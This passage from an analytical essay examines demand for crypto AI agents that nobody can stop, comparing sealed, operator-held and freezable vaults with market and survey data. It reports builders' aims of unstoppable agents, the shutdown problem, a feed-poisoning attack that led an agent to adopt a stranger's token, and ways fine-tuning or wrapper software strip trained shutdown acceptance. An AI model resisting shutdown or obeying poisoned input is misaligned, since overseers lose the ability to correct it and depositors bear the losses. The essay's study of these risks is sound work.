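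- **Never deceive, but owe nothing to strangers.** The agent must not deny what it is, and its creator may audit it, but it need not obey anyone else who gives it orders.

An automaton cannot edit these laws, and every child inherits them.

Most crypto projects gave the matter less thought than this, but COAI Research's *When AI Earns Its Own Existence*, a critique by a group that studies how to make AI do what people intend, has a section headed "A Constitution Is Not Alignment". There are at least three reasons to agree with that heading. First, the laws are text, and a model can fail to follow text it reads. Second, the protection against editing binds only the agent. The code's licence lets anyone download it, delete the laws and run the rest. Third, agents that earn more create more child agents. If being less honest earns more, the less honest lineages will tend to spread, even if every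 agent in them carries the same three laws.

None of the laws requires the agent to let its creator stop it, either. Wu Shuo Blockchain points out that tying an agent's survival to its bank balance resembles the shutdown problem in AI safety research, where a system pursuing almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it could not reach the goal afterwards. The first law addresses one version of this problem by requiring the agent to accept death rather than harm anyone, but an agent could resist shutdown without breaking that law if it harmed no one.

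### Patrons, sympathisers and declared intentions

Marc Andreessen, the best-known patron of a crypto agent, sent $50,000 in bitcoin to Truth Terminal. This was in effect a gift or grant, though XZ calls it an investment in an article on the history of the web. Sending bitcoin to a wallet doesn't buy a share of anything, and the GOAT coin did not exist until three months later. That makes the payment better evidence of sincere interest than any token purchase.

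Andreessen's gift shows that he would fund an AI to see what happened, but it is weak evidence that he wanted one nobody could stop. A billionaire might give that much out of curiosity, for amusement or for attention. The agent's operator could also switch it off at any time.

In October 2026, Wen's company, Conway Research, announced investments from Andreessen's a16z, from a fund that Anthropic runs with the venture firm Menlo Ventures, and from several well-known people in AI, 智东西 reported. It did not disclose the amounts. It also announced Underdog, a personal assistant that runs entirely on the user's own computer. Underdog waits for the user to approve a payment before buying anything, a step Wen had wanted to remove in February. The investors may have been backing Wen's talent or private AI at home, so the investments are not clear evidence that they wanted agents without an off switch.

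Automaton's sympathisers in crypto mostly defended the experiment. Nader Dabit, formerly of the crypto company Eigen Labs, told critics that the industry needed more people who build strange things, and that a bad idea could be left to die naturally. Wei Dai, a research partner at the investment firm 1kx (not the cryptographer of the same name), thought telling people what not to build was futile and preferred to shape the platforms that sovereign agents run on. A researcher who goes by Haotian came closest to wanting such agents for their own sake. According to Nancy, he was drawn to the story of agents that earn, pay their way and reproduce, and compared it to the awakening of silicon-based life.

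More direct evidence comes from Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy. In September 2026 he wrote in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, that he had met people, some of them "quite well-resourced", who told him they intended to release swarms of self-sovereign agents. Such agents would cover their own costs and would not depend on any single host. Some of these people saw the release as performance art, and others were convinced that computation can never be unsafe because it is only mathematics. Ball thinks such acts may one day count as crimes, "or at least grave sins".

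This is second-hand testimony about unnamed people, and Ball doesn't say how many there were. People say bold things at parties that they never do. The anecdote also suits his argument that self-sovereign AI is coming whatever anyone does. But he disapproves of the plan and has no evident reason to invent it. The claim is also not very surprising given what others have said in public, so it doesn't need much proof. The anecdote is good enough evidence that a few people with money have voiced this intention, but it doesn't show how many will act on it or whether their agents would last a week.

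One of the public cases fits Ball's description closely. In November 2024, Moloch Research, a company, launched an agent named NAVIR as a piece of performance art about an AI that hoards computing power. In a later white paper, the company described the possibility of unplugging an AI as a "fatal weakness". It planned to spread NAVIR across independent hosts in several countries, each paid from a different wallet, and promised that once it started "no one will have the power to stop it". These statements support the real-demand reading, but a white paper is partly an advertisement, and the company admitted that it was still refining the system.

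Even the people Ball describes don't all want the same thing. An artist who releases a swarm to make a point needs it to be unstoppable because the performance depends on it. Someone who believes software can't be dangerous sees no reason to keep an off switch, but doesn't particularly want an unstoppable agent. The second attitude is probably more common, and it could also lead to agents nobody can stop.

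### The ten-billion-dollar argument

Some writers worried about AI safety cite a much bigger number, the roughly $10 billion that agent tokens were worth in December 2024. *Trustless Autonomy*, by Hu and colleagues, repeats this figure. Many of the agents were advertised as free of human control, so these writers argue that a market of that size shows a large appetite for rogue AI.

The argument from market capitalisation is weaker than the evidence from a handful of builders, first because market capitalisation doesn't measure how much money people spent. If a coin has a billion units and someone buys 10,000 of them at one cent each, the buyer has paid $100, but the coin has a market capitalisation of $10 million. The sector's total adds up figures calculated this way, and it includes joke coins with no real agent. Most of the agents that did exist were chatbots that a person could switch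 off, so buyers who wanted rogue AI generally weren't getting it.

Token prices are also a poor measure of the desire for uncontrollable AI. Agent tokens lost around nine-tenths of their value within months, which would mean that this desire nearly vanished in the first half of 2025. But the builders of Spore.fun and NAVIR were still at work then. People like them don't need a ten-billion-dollar market, since one person can start a swarm with their savings.

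The craze did help them indirectly. ElizaOS, the toolkit Spore.fun used to build its agents, became popular because of the excitement over the ai16z coin.

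## The case that buyers wanted agents their operators could not tamper with

Someone can dislike an agent's missing off switch and buy the agent anyway. The speculation reading and the real-demand reading both overlook this, because they assume that buyers either ignored the missing switch or liked it. A bank customer may want a vault that the manager can't open, because managers sometimes steal. If the only such vault on the market also has no way to stop a malfunction, the customer may still choose it.

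Crypto investors have had plenty of reason to fear managers. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (Elem and Talmon, 2026) covers 705 crypto hacks and failures from 2016 to 2026. One of its categories combines phishing and some software bugs with rug pulls, in which insiders take investors' money and vanish. That category contains 94 cases and $7.41 billion in losses. An agent that keeps its own wallet key looks like a remedy for rug pulls because insiders can't move its money.

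### Wanting it for its own sake, or for what it does

A person wants something for its own sake if they would still want it even if it brought them nothing else. They want it as a means if they value it for what it gets them and would accept a substitute that worked equally well.

This distinction gives a test of what buyers of crypto agents wanted. Suppose a seller offers the same agent, with the same protection from its operator, plus a stop button that lets whoever presses it halt the agent but not take its money or change what it does. A buyer who wanted protection from the operator should accept the button, because software goes wrong, while one who wanted an agent beyond human control should refuse it.

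A buyer's refusal of a shutdown button is evidence of demand for AI that cannot be shut down only if the buyer believes the button is safe. A buyer who refuses it because they suspect a back door still wants protection from tampering.

Some of the sincere enthusiasts would probably accept a button that could only halt the agent. The people who built TEE_HEE complained that a human might be hiding behind an AI's account, and such a button would not make the agent's posts any less authentic. Researchers who want evolution without human favouritism could accept a switch that ended the whole experiment, since nobody could use it to favour one agent over another. But TEE_HEE's builders also wanted the agent to be like a tightrope walker without safety ropes, which rules out any stop button. The company behind NAVIR would presumably refuse too, since it called the possibility of unplugging an AI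 a fatal weakness.

### What the builders said

Hu and colleagues provide the most direct evidence about motives. They interviewed eight people who had deployed decentralised agents, for 60 to 90 minutes each. They asked what had drawn them to such agents, and had them imagine something going wrong. They also transcribed eight talks and panels from a 2025 Ethereum summit on agents, whose speakers included Vitalik Buterin and Shaw Walters. One researcher sorted the transcripts into themes, and the others reviewed the work.

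The main motive they found was distrust of people. One developer said that "AIs are not going to trick people like humans do". This is a poor reason, since Hu and colleagues list deception among the known faults of language models. Another developer worried that someone might hijack an agent after people had deposited money in it, and thought only sealed hardware could prevent this. Others distrusted any system controlled by a single company or administrator.

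Each of these reasons concerns a human who might cheat. Several interviewees were also happy to keep some way to stop an agent. One wanted human "counselors" who could veto risky actions. Another, who works for a company that hosts sealed agents, said its customers could choose whether one keyholder, several keyholders acting together, or a vote governs updates to an agent. He had also helped give Spore.fun's agents their rule for shutting down when their coins did badly.

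Hu and colleagues also list resistance to censorship among the motives, which comes closer to wanting an agent nobody can stop. But a person who fears censorship mainly wants to keep the off switch away from governments and platforms, and might be content for people they chose to hold it.

The study has serious limits as evidence about buyers. Hu and colleagues interviewed only eight people and found them partly by snowball sampling, or asking participants to suggest others, so the group may consist of people who know and agree with one another. Most were builders, and some work for companies that sell the infrastructure such agents run on, so "you can't trust people" is partly their sales pitch. When the interviewees described why investors trust these agents, they were guessing at other people's motives, and the study did not ask holders of GOAT or ai16z.

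A developer's remark suggests how tamper-proofing could matter to someone who only held a coin. The developer said of decentralised finance that "private keys are held by agents, not humans, so it won't be dumped". Dumping means selling a large holding all at once, which crashes the price for everybody else. If an agent's wallet contains a big share of its own coin, a human with the key can dump it. Sealing the key removes that danger, so even a pure speculator has a reason to prefer a sealed agent. The protection is partial, because insiders often hold coins in their own wallets and the agent itself can still sell.

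A game called Freysa is a clearer case of paying customers. Players paid to send messages to an agent that guarded a pot of money, and tried to talk it into handing the pot over. Hu and Rong report that people could override the agent's decisions only by persuading it. Players had an obvious reason to want that, because an organiser who could overrule the agent could keep the pot. But they would have had no reason to object to a stop button that refunded everyone.

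Some independent evidence suggests that distrust of people pushes users towards AI. In *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans*, Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas (2025) gave 55 Colombian students 30 everyday situations, such as wanting revenge on someone or needing the year of an invention. For each one, the students chose an AI chatbot, a voice assistant, a peer, an adult or a priest as a guide. They chose adults 35 per cent of the time and the chatbot 28 per cent. Students who said they trusted priests, peers and adults less were more likely to choose the chatbot.

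The sample is tiny, and asking for advice is very different from handing over savings. But the students' distrust led them to products such as ChatGPT, which a company can switch off at any time, so distrusting the people around you doesn't necessarily lead to wanting an AI that nobody controls.

People who run agents, rather than deposit money with them, have a still plainer motive. Hu and Fangting (2026) write in *Agent Inheritance Protocol* that people put agents on this kind of infrastructure mainly to earn money. The owner sets the goal, keeps the owner's keys and collects the profit. Such an owner wants the agent to obey, so having no way to stop it is a hazard. If the owner dies or loses the keys, the agent can keep trading and nobody can correct it. Hu and Fangting respond with a fictional technical standard, dated 2035, that requires every agent to have a human owner and a named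 heir.

### A vault with a million dollars in it

Suppose an agent trades with $1 million of depositors' money. Its makers could arrange things in three ways:

- In an operator's vault, the person who runs the agent holds the wallet's key. They can stop the agent at any time, and they can also take the money.
- In a sealed vault, the agent's key exists only inside a TEE and nobody can stop the agent. The operator can't steal, and can't help if something goes wrong.
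- In a freezable vault, the key is also sealed, but a group of, say, seven unrelated parties can halt trading if five of them agree. They can't withdraw anything.

The freezable vault keeps the money in a smart contract instead of an ordinary wallet. The contract carries out trades signed with the agent's sealed key. Any five of the seven signers can freeze the contract, after which it rejects the agent's orders and depositors can only withdraw their own shares. No function in the contract sends money to the signers, so even if all seven conspired, they could halt trading but not take anyone's money.

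Depositors need some way to stop an agent because sealing it doesn't prevent outsiders from fooling it. One developer told Hu and colleagues that adversaries had flooded a Spore.fun agent's social media feed with posts about "Betty's token" until the agent treated the token as its own. The hardware worked as designed, since the attack came through the feed the agent normally read.

Elem and Talmon offer a formula for comparing arrangements like these:

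expected cost = C + Σ Pr[h] × (T × D(h) + B)

Here h is a type of emergency, Pr[h] is its probability, D(h) is the money lost per minute while it lasts, and T is the time needed to stop it. B is the one-off disruption caused by stopping it. C is the ongoing cost to depositors of giving somebody emergency powers, even if nobody uses them.

This example leaves out B and C for now and uses invented figures for the risks and the rate of loss. It assumes a 10 per cent chance each year that an attacker tricks the agent into paying out $2,000 a minute. In an operator's vault, it adds a 5 per cent chance each year that the operator steals everything. The stopping times come from Elem and Talmon, who found 52 well-documented emergencies in which somebody stepped in. Fixed keyholders typically contained the trouble in about 30 minutes and councils in 60 to 90, so the example uses 75 for the freezable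 vault.

| Vault | Loss if the agent is tricked | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's | $60,000 | $56,000 |
| Sealed, no stop | $1,000,000 | $100,000 |
| Freezable | $150,000 | $15,000 |

The operator's vault loses an average of $50,000 a year to theft and $6,000 to trickery. The sealed vault loses nothing to theft, but an attack on it runs for over eight hours, until the money is gone.

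With these numbers, the sealed vault is the worst of the three. It beats the operator's vault only if the chance of theft rises above about 9.4 per cent a year. If those two vaults were the only ones on offer, depositors who thought theft that likely would be right to choose an agent nobody can stop, and their choice would look the same as that of people who love unstoppable AI. The freezable vault beats the sealed one however likely theft is, because it protects just as well against the operator.

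Freezable vaults have less of an advantage when attacks are fast. Some attacks finish within a single transaction, so a council that needs an hour to act saves nothing, and a freezable vault does as badly as a sealed one.

Parts of the freezable vault already exist. The exchange Curve has an emergency committee that can halt the issue of new reward coins but, by design, can't freeze deposits or withdrawals. *Key Management for Autonomous AI Agents with Crypto Wallets*, a post on a forum for Ethereum researchers, describes the builders' problem as protecting a user's money even if someone takes over the server where the agent runs. In one proposed design, the key stays on the user's phone, which signs a transaction only if the server proves mathematically that the published program chose it. The owner could then stop the agent from spending by turning off the phone. Such proofs are still very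 hard to produce for advanced models. Another design splits the key among several computers so that no single one can spend.

### Is any stop a point of control?

Builders argue that sealed agents exist so that nobody has to trust any particular person, and that a freezable vault requires that trust again. Hu and colleagues agree that a kill switch defeats the purpose because it keeps humans in central control. Anyone who can halt the agent can threaten to do so, and others can bribe, hack or sue that person.

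Events on Arbitrum, a network that runs on top of Ethereum, provide some support for this view. In April 2026, attackers stole $292 million from a project called Kelp DAO and held about $70 million of it on Arbitrum as 30,766 ether, Ethereum's currency. Arbitrum has a twelve-member Security Council, and any nine members can act together in an emergency. According to Arbitrum's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026), the council briefly replaced the contract that carries messages between the two networks with a version that let it send a transaction as if the thief had sent it. The council used this to move the ether to an address from which only a vote could release it, then restored the original contract.

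This was a good outcome, but as a commenter on the announcement pointed out, the council had shown that it could impersonate any address, so it could have emptied an innocent person's wallet the same way. *DeFi exploits, on-chain interventions, and the private key*, a briefing by the law firm Travers Smith, calls the decision "surprising and perhaps controversial". Other commenters asked what would stop the council from using the power again. The council used it again on 30 October, after a hack of the exchange Binance, according to 品傳媒's *幣安提案Arbitrum DAO 取回遭凍結8,426枚ETH與ARB* (2026).

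The council's freeze also allowed outsiders to lay claim to the money. Holders of Arbitrum's token voted by 91 per cent to release the Kelp funds to a recovery effort. But The Block's *Arbitrum DAO approves $70 million ETH release for Kelp DAO recovery* (2026) reports that a US court had already restricted the transfer, on the ground that the money should go to people with old judgments against North Korea. By late May, the holders were voting on an amended release to comply with a court order.

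Depositors can be worse off when nobody can stop a system, and the exchange Balancer is an unusually clear example. Some of its pools of customers' money had a pause button that expired after a fixed period, so that eventually nobody could control them, which made them more trustworthy in the builders' sense. In November 2025 an attacker exploited a flaw in these pools. The theft succeeded in the older pools, where the button had expired, but in the newer ones the team pressed pause and contained the loss. The pools were similar enough for this to be fairly good evidence that the button made the difference.

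Any stop mechanism is a point of control, as the builders say, but how much it controls depends on the design. Arbitrum's council could rewrite the network's contracts, which gave it the power to steal, while Curve's committee can't touch withdrawals. Hu and Rong make a similar argument for the technology in general, that treating every possible intervention as a weakness is a design choice and not a technical requirement.

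A council that can only freeze an agent can still do damage. If the agent has borrowed against its holdings and a bribed council freezes it while prices are falling, it can't add collateral, and the lender may sell the holdings at a bad price. This damage is part of C in the formula. In the invented example, C would have to exceed $85,000 a year, or 8.5 per cent of the deposits, before the sealed vault became the better choice. That seems high for a power that can't take money, although nobody has measured C. Elem and Talmon describe C as an aid to thinking rather than a quantity designers can confidently estimate. They recommend making councils seek fresh approval at regular intervals, which should keep C down.

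The people who run the StakeWise project seem to have drawn this distinction in practice. After the Balancer theft, its emergency group recovered $20.7 million by destroying tokens in the thief's wallet and issuing replacements to an address the project controlled. The team then started a vote to give up that power. Trying to give it up just after it had worked suggests that they disliked standing powers. But the same power could be used to steal from depositors, so a depositor who only wanted protection would also have good reason to vote to remove it.

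Even if a freezable vault serves depositors better, it takes effort to set up, because someone has to find several independent parties willing to watch the agent day and night. That is part of why more agents don't have one. The law may matter as well. A developer told Hu and colleagues that because his team controlled whether its agent kept running, the team remained legally responsible for whatever the agent did. This belief gives an operator a reason, unrelated to depositors' safety or the agent's freedom, to give up the power to stop an agent. Giving up control may not remove the liability, but an operator might try it in the hope that it does.

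### Not wanting an AI company to cut you off

Many people who talk about "unstoppable" AI worry instead that an AI company will cut them off. In 2026 Yat Siu, co-founder of the crypto company Animoca Brands, warned traders about depending on AI that somebody else can withdraw. If a trader's program sends every decision to a rented model and the company bans the account, the trader's open positions are left unmanaged. Several people whom Hu and colleagues interviewed pointed out that most crypto agents have this weakness.

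Some companies respond to this worry by selling access to open-weight models with private inference, which means they process requests without reading them or keeping copies. Venice.ai, founded by Erik Voorhees, is one of the best known, though it also has a coin, so some of the money around it comes from speculators. Other services run models inside TEEs for the same purpose. Anyone who wants to be certain of keeping access can download the model.

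These customers want to control their models themselves. A trader who runs a model on their own computer can stop, retrain or delete it, and no company can do so. An agent that obeyed nobody would be no better for the trader than a rented model, because the trader would not control it either. If the model ignored an instruction to stop trading, its owner would consider it broken.

The stop button test gives the same result. These customers would accept a private model with a stop button that only they can press, because that is more or less what they were trying to buy. They would refuse a button controlled by OpenAI or a government, even one that couldn't affect their money. Their objection is to who controls the button, so it shouldn't count as demand for AI that cannot be shut down.

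If a private model causes harm, the police or a court can order the person running it to turn it off. That person may refuse, or be hard to find, but they could comply. If a sealed agent with no stop mechanism causes harm, even a cooperative operator can't shut it down.

Still, both kinds of customer need much of the same equipment: open-weight models, computing power that doesn't depend on one company, and hardware that keeps the host out. So people who want private AI help pay for infrastructure that someone else can use to run an agent nobody controls.

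## What token prices and later use can show about buyers' wishes

Hardly any buyers of agent tokens left a record of why they bought, so their reasons have to be inferred from what they did, a method economists call revealed preference. Someone who chooses one of two things at the same price presumably wanted that one more. This works well enough for things people buy to use. Someone who pays extra for a quiet dishwasher, for example, probably dislikes noise. But the method assumes that buyers know what they are getting and have a real alternative. If no sealed vault on the market has a stop button, a depositor's choice of a sealed vault reveals little about whether they want a stop button.

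A purchase is much weaker evidence of what the buyer wants when the buyer plans to resell. A ticket tout who buys 200 concert seats may hate the band, and the purchase only shows what the tout thinks fans will pay. The tout soon finds out whether those fans exist, because a concert has a date when people have to turn up. An agent token has no such date, so traders can resell it indefinitely without it ever reaching someone who wants it for anything other than resale.

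### Splitting a price in two

A simple model separates the two motives:

price = H + R / (1 + r)

H is what holding the coin is worth to the buyer, apart from any sale. R is the price the buyer expects to sell it for, and r is the return they require for waiting and taking the risk.

Suppose two people each buy a coin for $100, plan to sell after a month, and require a 25 per cent return. One doesn't care about the agent (H = 0) and expects to sell for $125, which is worth $125 / 1.25 = $100 today. The other loves the idea of an agent nobody can stop and would pay $40 just to hold the coin for the month. This buyer expects to sell for $75, which is worth $75 / 1.25 = $60 today, and the $40 brings the total to $100. The two purchases look identical on the public ledger, so the peak price can't show which kind of buyer was more common.

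Agent tokens lost 93 per cent on average in the crash. A $100 coin that fell by that much would be worth $7. That price is made up of H, what buyers will pay to hold the coin, and R, what they will pay for the hope of reselling it. Nobody can sell a coin for less than nothing, so R is at least zero and H is at most $7. If H had been higher, people would have bought the coin to keep, and the price would have risen. So if buyers' tastes didn't change, at least $93 of the original $100 was hope of resale. The true H is probably lower than $7, because people who buy a fallen coin usually expect to get something back for it.

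The same calculation for the whole sector, whose market capitalisation peaked at about $20 billion, leaves at most $1.4 billion. This estimate is very rough, because the 93 per cent is an average for one sample of tokens and market capitalisation isn't money that people spent. The $1.4 billion also covers every reason for holding a coin other than resale, including enjoying the joke, belonging to a community, and needing VIRTUAL to buy other coins on its platform.

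The share that belongs to independent agents is probably far smaller. Of the 855 projects that Shen and colleagues classified, ten had descriptions in which an agent helps run an organisation, for example by voting or acting as its "CEO". In September 2026 the ten were together worth $1.39 billion, but nearly all of that was Internet Computer, a general-purpose blockchain. The other nine were together worth $50 million, about 0.3 per cent of the value of all the classified projects. An agent that votes may still have an off switch, so this is only a rough guide to how much money went to projects that claimed independence for their agents.

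The $7 limit would be wrong if tastes changed. People may have wanted independent agents in January 2025 and got bored of them by June. Or they may still have wanted one but decided that the agent behind their coin was fake. That kind of disappointment would usually hit projects one at a time, as buyers discovered each fake, but most of the tokens peaked within a few weeks of each other. A general loss of faith in agents could still have hit them all at once, and prices can't rule that out.

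A low price can also hide a few people who care a lot. Suppose a coin has a million units, and 200 enthusiasts would each pay $50 a unit for 100 units. Together they would hold 20,000 units, or 2 per cent of the supply. The price depends on what other people will pay for the remaining 98 per cent. If that is $7, the enthusiasts pay $7 too. So the limit applies to the buyers who set the price, but not to every holder.

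The biggest problem is that the model measures the wish for a coin, which a person who wants an unstoppable agent doesn't need. The code for ElizaOS and Automaton is free, so such a person can download it, rent sealed hardware and start an agent without buying any token. Buying GOAT would not have given them any say over Truth Terminal. H could therefore be zero for every agent token even if many people wanted unstoppable agents.

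### What outlasted the fall

Paying to keep an agent running is better evidence than buying its coin, because used computing can't be resold. Dean Ball notes in Hyperdimensional's *On the Loose* that frontier language models are nearly unique among software in costing a significant amount each time they run. An agent that is still running must therefore have funding from someone or income of its own. There seem to be no public figures for what people spend on running crypto agents. The available evidence is less direct: which coins still trade, which projects still update their code, and what agents pay for things.

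The 275 tokens that Shen and colleagues followed from April 2025 had lost 36.4 per cent of their value by 1 September 2026. Hardly any of that loss, $236 million, came from the 80 tokens that had stopped trading. The rest came from price falls among the 195 that still traded.

They also followed a separate set of projects, found by searching for web pages from before April 2025. Of the 77 that had a market capitalisation at the time, 59 still had one and still counted as AI agent projects in September 2026. The median survivor had kept 21.8 per cent of its value. These results understate the losses since the peak, which came three months before the starting date. A coin that had lost 80 per cent by April 2025, and then kept 21.8 per cent of what remained, would be at about 4 per cent of its peak.

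Survival is also an easy test to pass, because a coin can keep trading when nobody is working on the project. Shen and colleagues checked 364 projects that had both a token and public code. They counted a token as alive if it was worth more than $1 million, and the code as alive if somebody had updated it in the past 180 days.

| | Code alive | Code stale |
|---|---|---|
| **Token alive** | 120 | 50 |
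| **Token dead** | 107 | 87 |

The 50 live tokens with stale code are consistent with speculation, since people were still trading coins whose developers had apparently stopped work. In the 107 projects with dead tokens and live code, developers kept working when they had little left to gain from the token's price. Some may have been hoping for a recovery, but many probably cared about what they were building.

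Two projects in the matched set, Theoriq and Venice.ai, more than doubled in value, rising 12.8 and 12.5 times. If Venice's coin rose because of its private AI service, that is evidence of demand for AI that users control themselves and can still turn off. But two coins out of 59 are weak evidence, and traders had also bid up coins of this type after the US government switched off Fable 5.

Differences between types of project give the tamper-proofing explanation a little support. Projects that verify agents' work or record their reputations kept a median of 53 per cent of their value, compared with 9 per cent for agents that trade or manage portfolios. We would expect roughly this pattern if buyers cared more about checking agents than about agents acting alone. But each type contains only a few projects, and Shen and colleagues rely on the figures only to rank the types.

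Token data leave out developers who never issued a token. Shen and colleagues searched GitHub, the code-sharing site, for projects started after April 2025. They found 441 with no token, of which 266 had been updated in the previous 180 days. The developers of these projects had no coin to promote, although some may launch one later. Some of the projects are only sample code or demonstrations. Most of the code turned up in the search because it mentioned technical standards for functions such as payments and identity, which an agent might use whether or not anyone can stop it.

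### Half a million registrations and very little money

One of those standards, ERC-8004, has provided a public register of agents on Ethereum and other blockchains since January 2026, so that strangers can look them up. Shen and colleagues counted 530,266 registrations by 1 September, but this may overstate the number of agents because registering is cheap and open to anyone. On BNB Chain, which had the most entries, 264,877 addresses had registered an average of about 1.2 agents each. Shen and colleagues think this looks like airdrop farming, in which people open many wallets in the hope of collecting free tokens.

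Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, checked the agent entries on three blockchains up to 13 May. Each agent is supposed to have a file describing it, which can list the services it offers. Only 3 per cent of agents on Ethereum, 4 per cent on BNB Chain and 15 per cent on Base had a valid file and at least one declared service. That is roughly 12,000 of the 173,473 agents, and some of their declared services may not work.

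In *The Web4 Agent Economy*, Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026) sampled 605 wallets linked to registered agents that offer tools to other programs, and found that 445 had sent at least one transaction between January and August 2026. A good share of the more serious entries therefore belong to somebody active. When an agent had no wallet of its own, the researchers used its owner's, so some of these transactions may be the owner's personal trading.

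Payments are only slightly harder to fake than registrations. Shen and colleagues found 432,913 automated payments, totaling $130,171, made from November 2025 to 1 September 2026 through x402, the payment standard that automatons use. The median payment was about a tenth of a cent. In March 2026, the busiest month, agents and other programs made 240,098 payments totaling $326.

Most of the money moved on one day, 4 December 2025, and much of it passed along a chain. Someone sent $9,997, the recipient sent on half of it, the next recipient sent on half of that, and so on, and each transfer was added to the total. Shen and colleagues estimate that at least 42 per cent of that day's volume was the same dollars counted again. They conclude that the payment system works but is "economically negligible".

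By August, traffic on one route for x402 payments on one blockchain had fallen to 1,098 payments a month, but that doesn't mean automated payments were dying out. Jin and colleagues also counted payments that bypass this route and found 11.64 million in 30 days, worth $639,049. The average payment was only about five and a half cents.

This money went to 84,314 sellers, an average of less than $8 each for the month. Eight dollars would cover little of an agent's monthly running costs, which Qu and colleagues break down into model calls, paid tools, server rental, transaction fees and failed attempts. The average is crude, since a few sellers may earn much more and many are probably ordinary businesses selling data. Agents can also earn money in other ways, such as trading.

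*OpenLife* (2026), an artificial-life experiment outside crypto, reports that one of its agents first earned income outside an assigned task on day 85, when a stranger paid $5 for a book of the agent's essays. So most agents that are still running probably depend on a person who pays the bills. That person must have a reason for wanting the agent, but the payment records don't show what it is.

### Could anyone have stopped these agents?

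None of these figures shows whether anyone could stop the agents. The register's files describe an agent's services and how others can check it, but Xiong and colleagues list no field for who can shut it down. A payment of a tenth of a cent looks the same whether the program that sent it runs on a laptop or in sealed hardware that its maker can't reach.

Some indirect evidence suggests that most of these agents could be stopped. Ethereum has types of account that let an owner give an agent limited spending powers and revoke them later. Shen and colleagues found only two code repositories out of 560 that mentioned these accounts, and infer that nearly all agents use either a plain private key or their operator's own wallet. An operator who pays from their own wallet can cut the agent off at any time. If the agent uses a plain key, whether someone can stop it depends on who has a copy, which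 usually includes the developer unless they have sealed the key.

A count of the agents that are hardest to stop would help, but nobody seems to have published one. The latest public figure for automatons appears to be Sigil Wen's claim in February 2026 that thousands were running. In an undated update to the project's page, Wen wrote that he had bought more servers for automatons, which suggests that demand for hosting was growing at that point. The update doesn't show how many automatons were still running after the spring. There doesn't seem to be a published count of agents running in trusted execution environments (TEEs) either.

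The most independent kind of AI agent may not exist yet. In late October 2026 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published a report on "sovereign agents", which run outside human control and pursue their own survival with goals that change over time. *Guilty On Two Counts* (Hermes, 2026), a blog post written by an AI, quotes this line from the report: "If sovereign agents are not already possible, they will be soon." If specialists were unsure in late 2026 whether such agents were possible, very few buyers in January 2025 can have been paying for one, although they may have been betting that one would arrive. The report's definition requires more than unstoppable deployment, so this doubt doesn't extend to simpler locked agents like those of Spore.fun.

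### Observations that would separate the explanations

Better evidence would come from situations where the three explanations predict different things. The table lists some. In it, a "freeze button" is a stop button that can only halt the agent.

| Observation | If buyers were speculating | If some want unstoppable agents for their own sake | If buyers wanted protection from operators |
|---|---|---|---|
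| Prices of one agent, not for resale, in three versions: run by an operator, sealed, and sealed with a freeze button | Little difference | Some people pay most for the sealed version with no button | Both sealed versions cost more than the operator's, and the button doesn't lower the price |
| Use of sealed agents that have no token | Almost none | People run them at their own expense, even when the agents hold no money | Mostly agents that look after other people's money |
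| A project adds a freeze button to a sealed agent | The price follows whatever story traders tell about it | Some holders leave in protest | Holders stay, or more arrive |
| Buyers check the certificate showing what software the sealed chip runs | Rarely | Often, to look for a hidden off switch | Often, to look for a hidden way to take the money |
| Survey question: would you accept a freeze button? | Indifferent, unless it affects the price | No | Yes |

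The price comparison would be the most informative, provided that buyers can't resell what they buy, as with a subscription. *PRISM-X* (2026), a study of personalised AI models, has a method for measuring what people would really pay for one. Participants state the most they would pay for a weekly subscription to each of four AI assistants, and the researchers pick one assistant at random. Anyone who bid at least what the service costs to provide gets access at that cost. Everyone else gets no access and pays nothing.

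The bid doesn't affect the price, so people do best by bidding what the item is worth to them. Suppose a subscription is worth $8 to someone. If they bid $4 and the price is $5, they miss a bargain. If they bid $12 and the price is $10, they pay $10 for something worth $8 to them. The same method could measure what buyers would pay for a sealed agent with a freeze button and for one without.

Nobody seems to have run such a test on crypto agents. The closest is an experiment with business software in *Human-AI Agent Interaction in a Business Context* (2026), by Paimann, Valarini and Juhl, who all work at the software company SAP. They showed 107 people who use AI at work pairs of screens from an imaginary agent that helps a logistics worker load trucks. The screens differed in whether the user could stop or pause the agent, how much it explained, and whether it gave a warning when it was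 unsure. This method, called a discrete choice experiment, lets researchers estimate how much each feature matters to people from their repeated choices between versions. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) also uses it.

The stop button made people 5.1 percentage points more likely to choose a screen (95 per cent confidence interval 0.0 to 10.1), but the effect was no longer statistically significant once the researchers corrected for testing several features. A full explanation of what the agent was doing added 37.8 points, and the warning added 22.5.

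Earlier in the same project, 22 software and business professionals ranked human control as the most important quality of an agent, and 86 per cent of them picked the ability to intervene, override or disengage it as a top criterion. So people may say they want to be able to stop an agent and then hardly consider this when choosing one. The two groups were different people and the trucks were imaginary, so the gap may be smaller in real life. Still, it is a reason not to rely on survey answers alone. Someone who buys an agent with no off switch may also not have thought much about the switch.

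Other studies find that people like to stay in charge. In *Controllable Complementarity* (2025), 116 people played a game with AI partners and strongly preferred the ones whose behaviour they could adjust. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), people's written answers showed a preference for letting an AI do much of a task while a human kept oversight or the final decision. Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, argues on theoretical grounds that financial agents gain value as people find more tasks they can safely delegate, and that maximising the agents' autonomy doesn't add value by itself.

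These results make it unlikely that most people would pay extra for an agent nobody can stop. But the hype could still reflect real demand from a minority, which averages can easily hide. If one person in a hundred wanted such an agent, the SAP experiment would have included about one such person. A useful study would have to recruit people who have already run or funded sealed agents and report each person's bid separately.

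## How well trained shutdown acceptance survives once a model's weights are public

Someone who wants an agent that resists being stopped can download an open-weight model and change it instead of building one from scratch. Fine-tuning a copy for another purpose could accidentally remove its trained shutdown acceptance. Someone could also train it out deliberately, or leave the model unchanged and write software that keeps it running whether or not it accepts shutdown.

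Models do seem to lose trained shutdown acceptance by accident, but unevenly and in ways that are hard to predict. Removing it deliberately probably takes few resources, and the right software can make it irrelevant whether the model accepts shutdown. Most of the research on accidental loss and deliberate removal is about a different trained behaviour, refusing harmful requests, and it is a better guide to deliberate removal than to accidental loss.

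### What unmodified models do when someone tells them to stop

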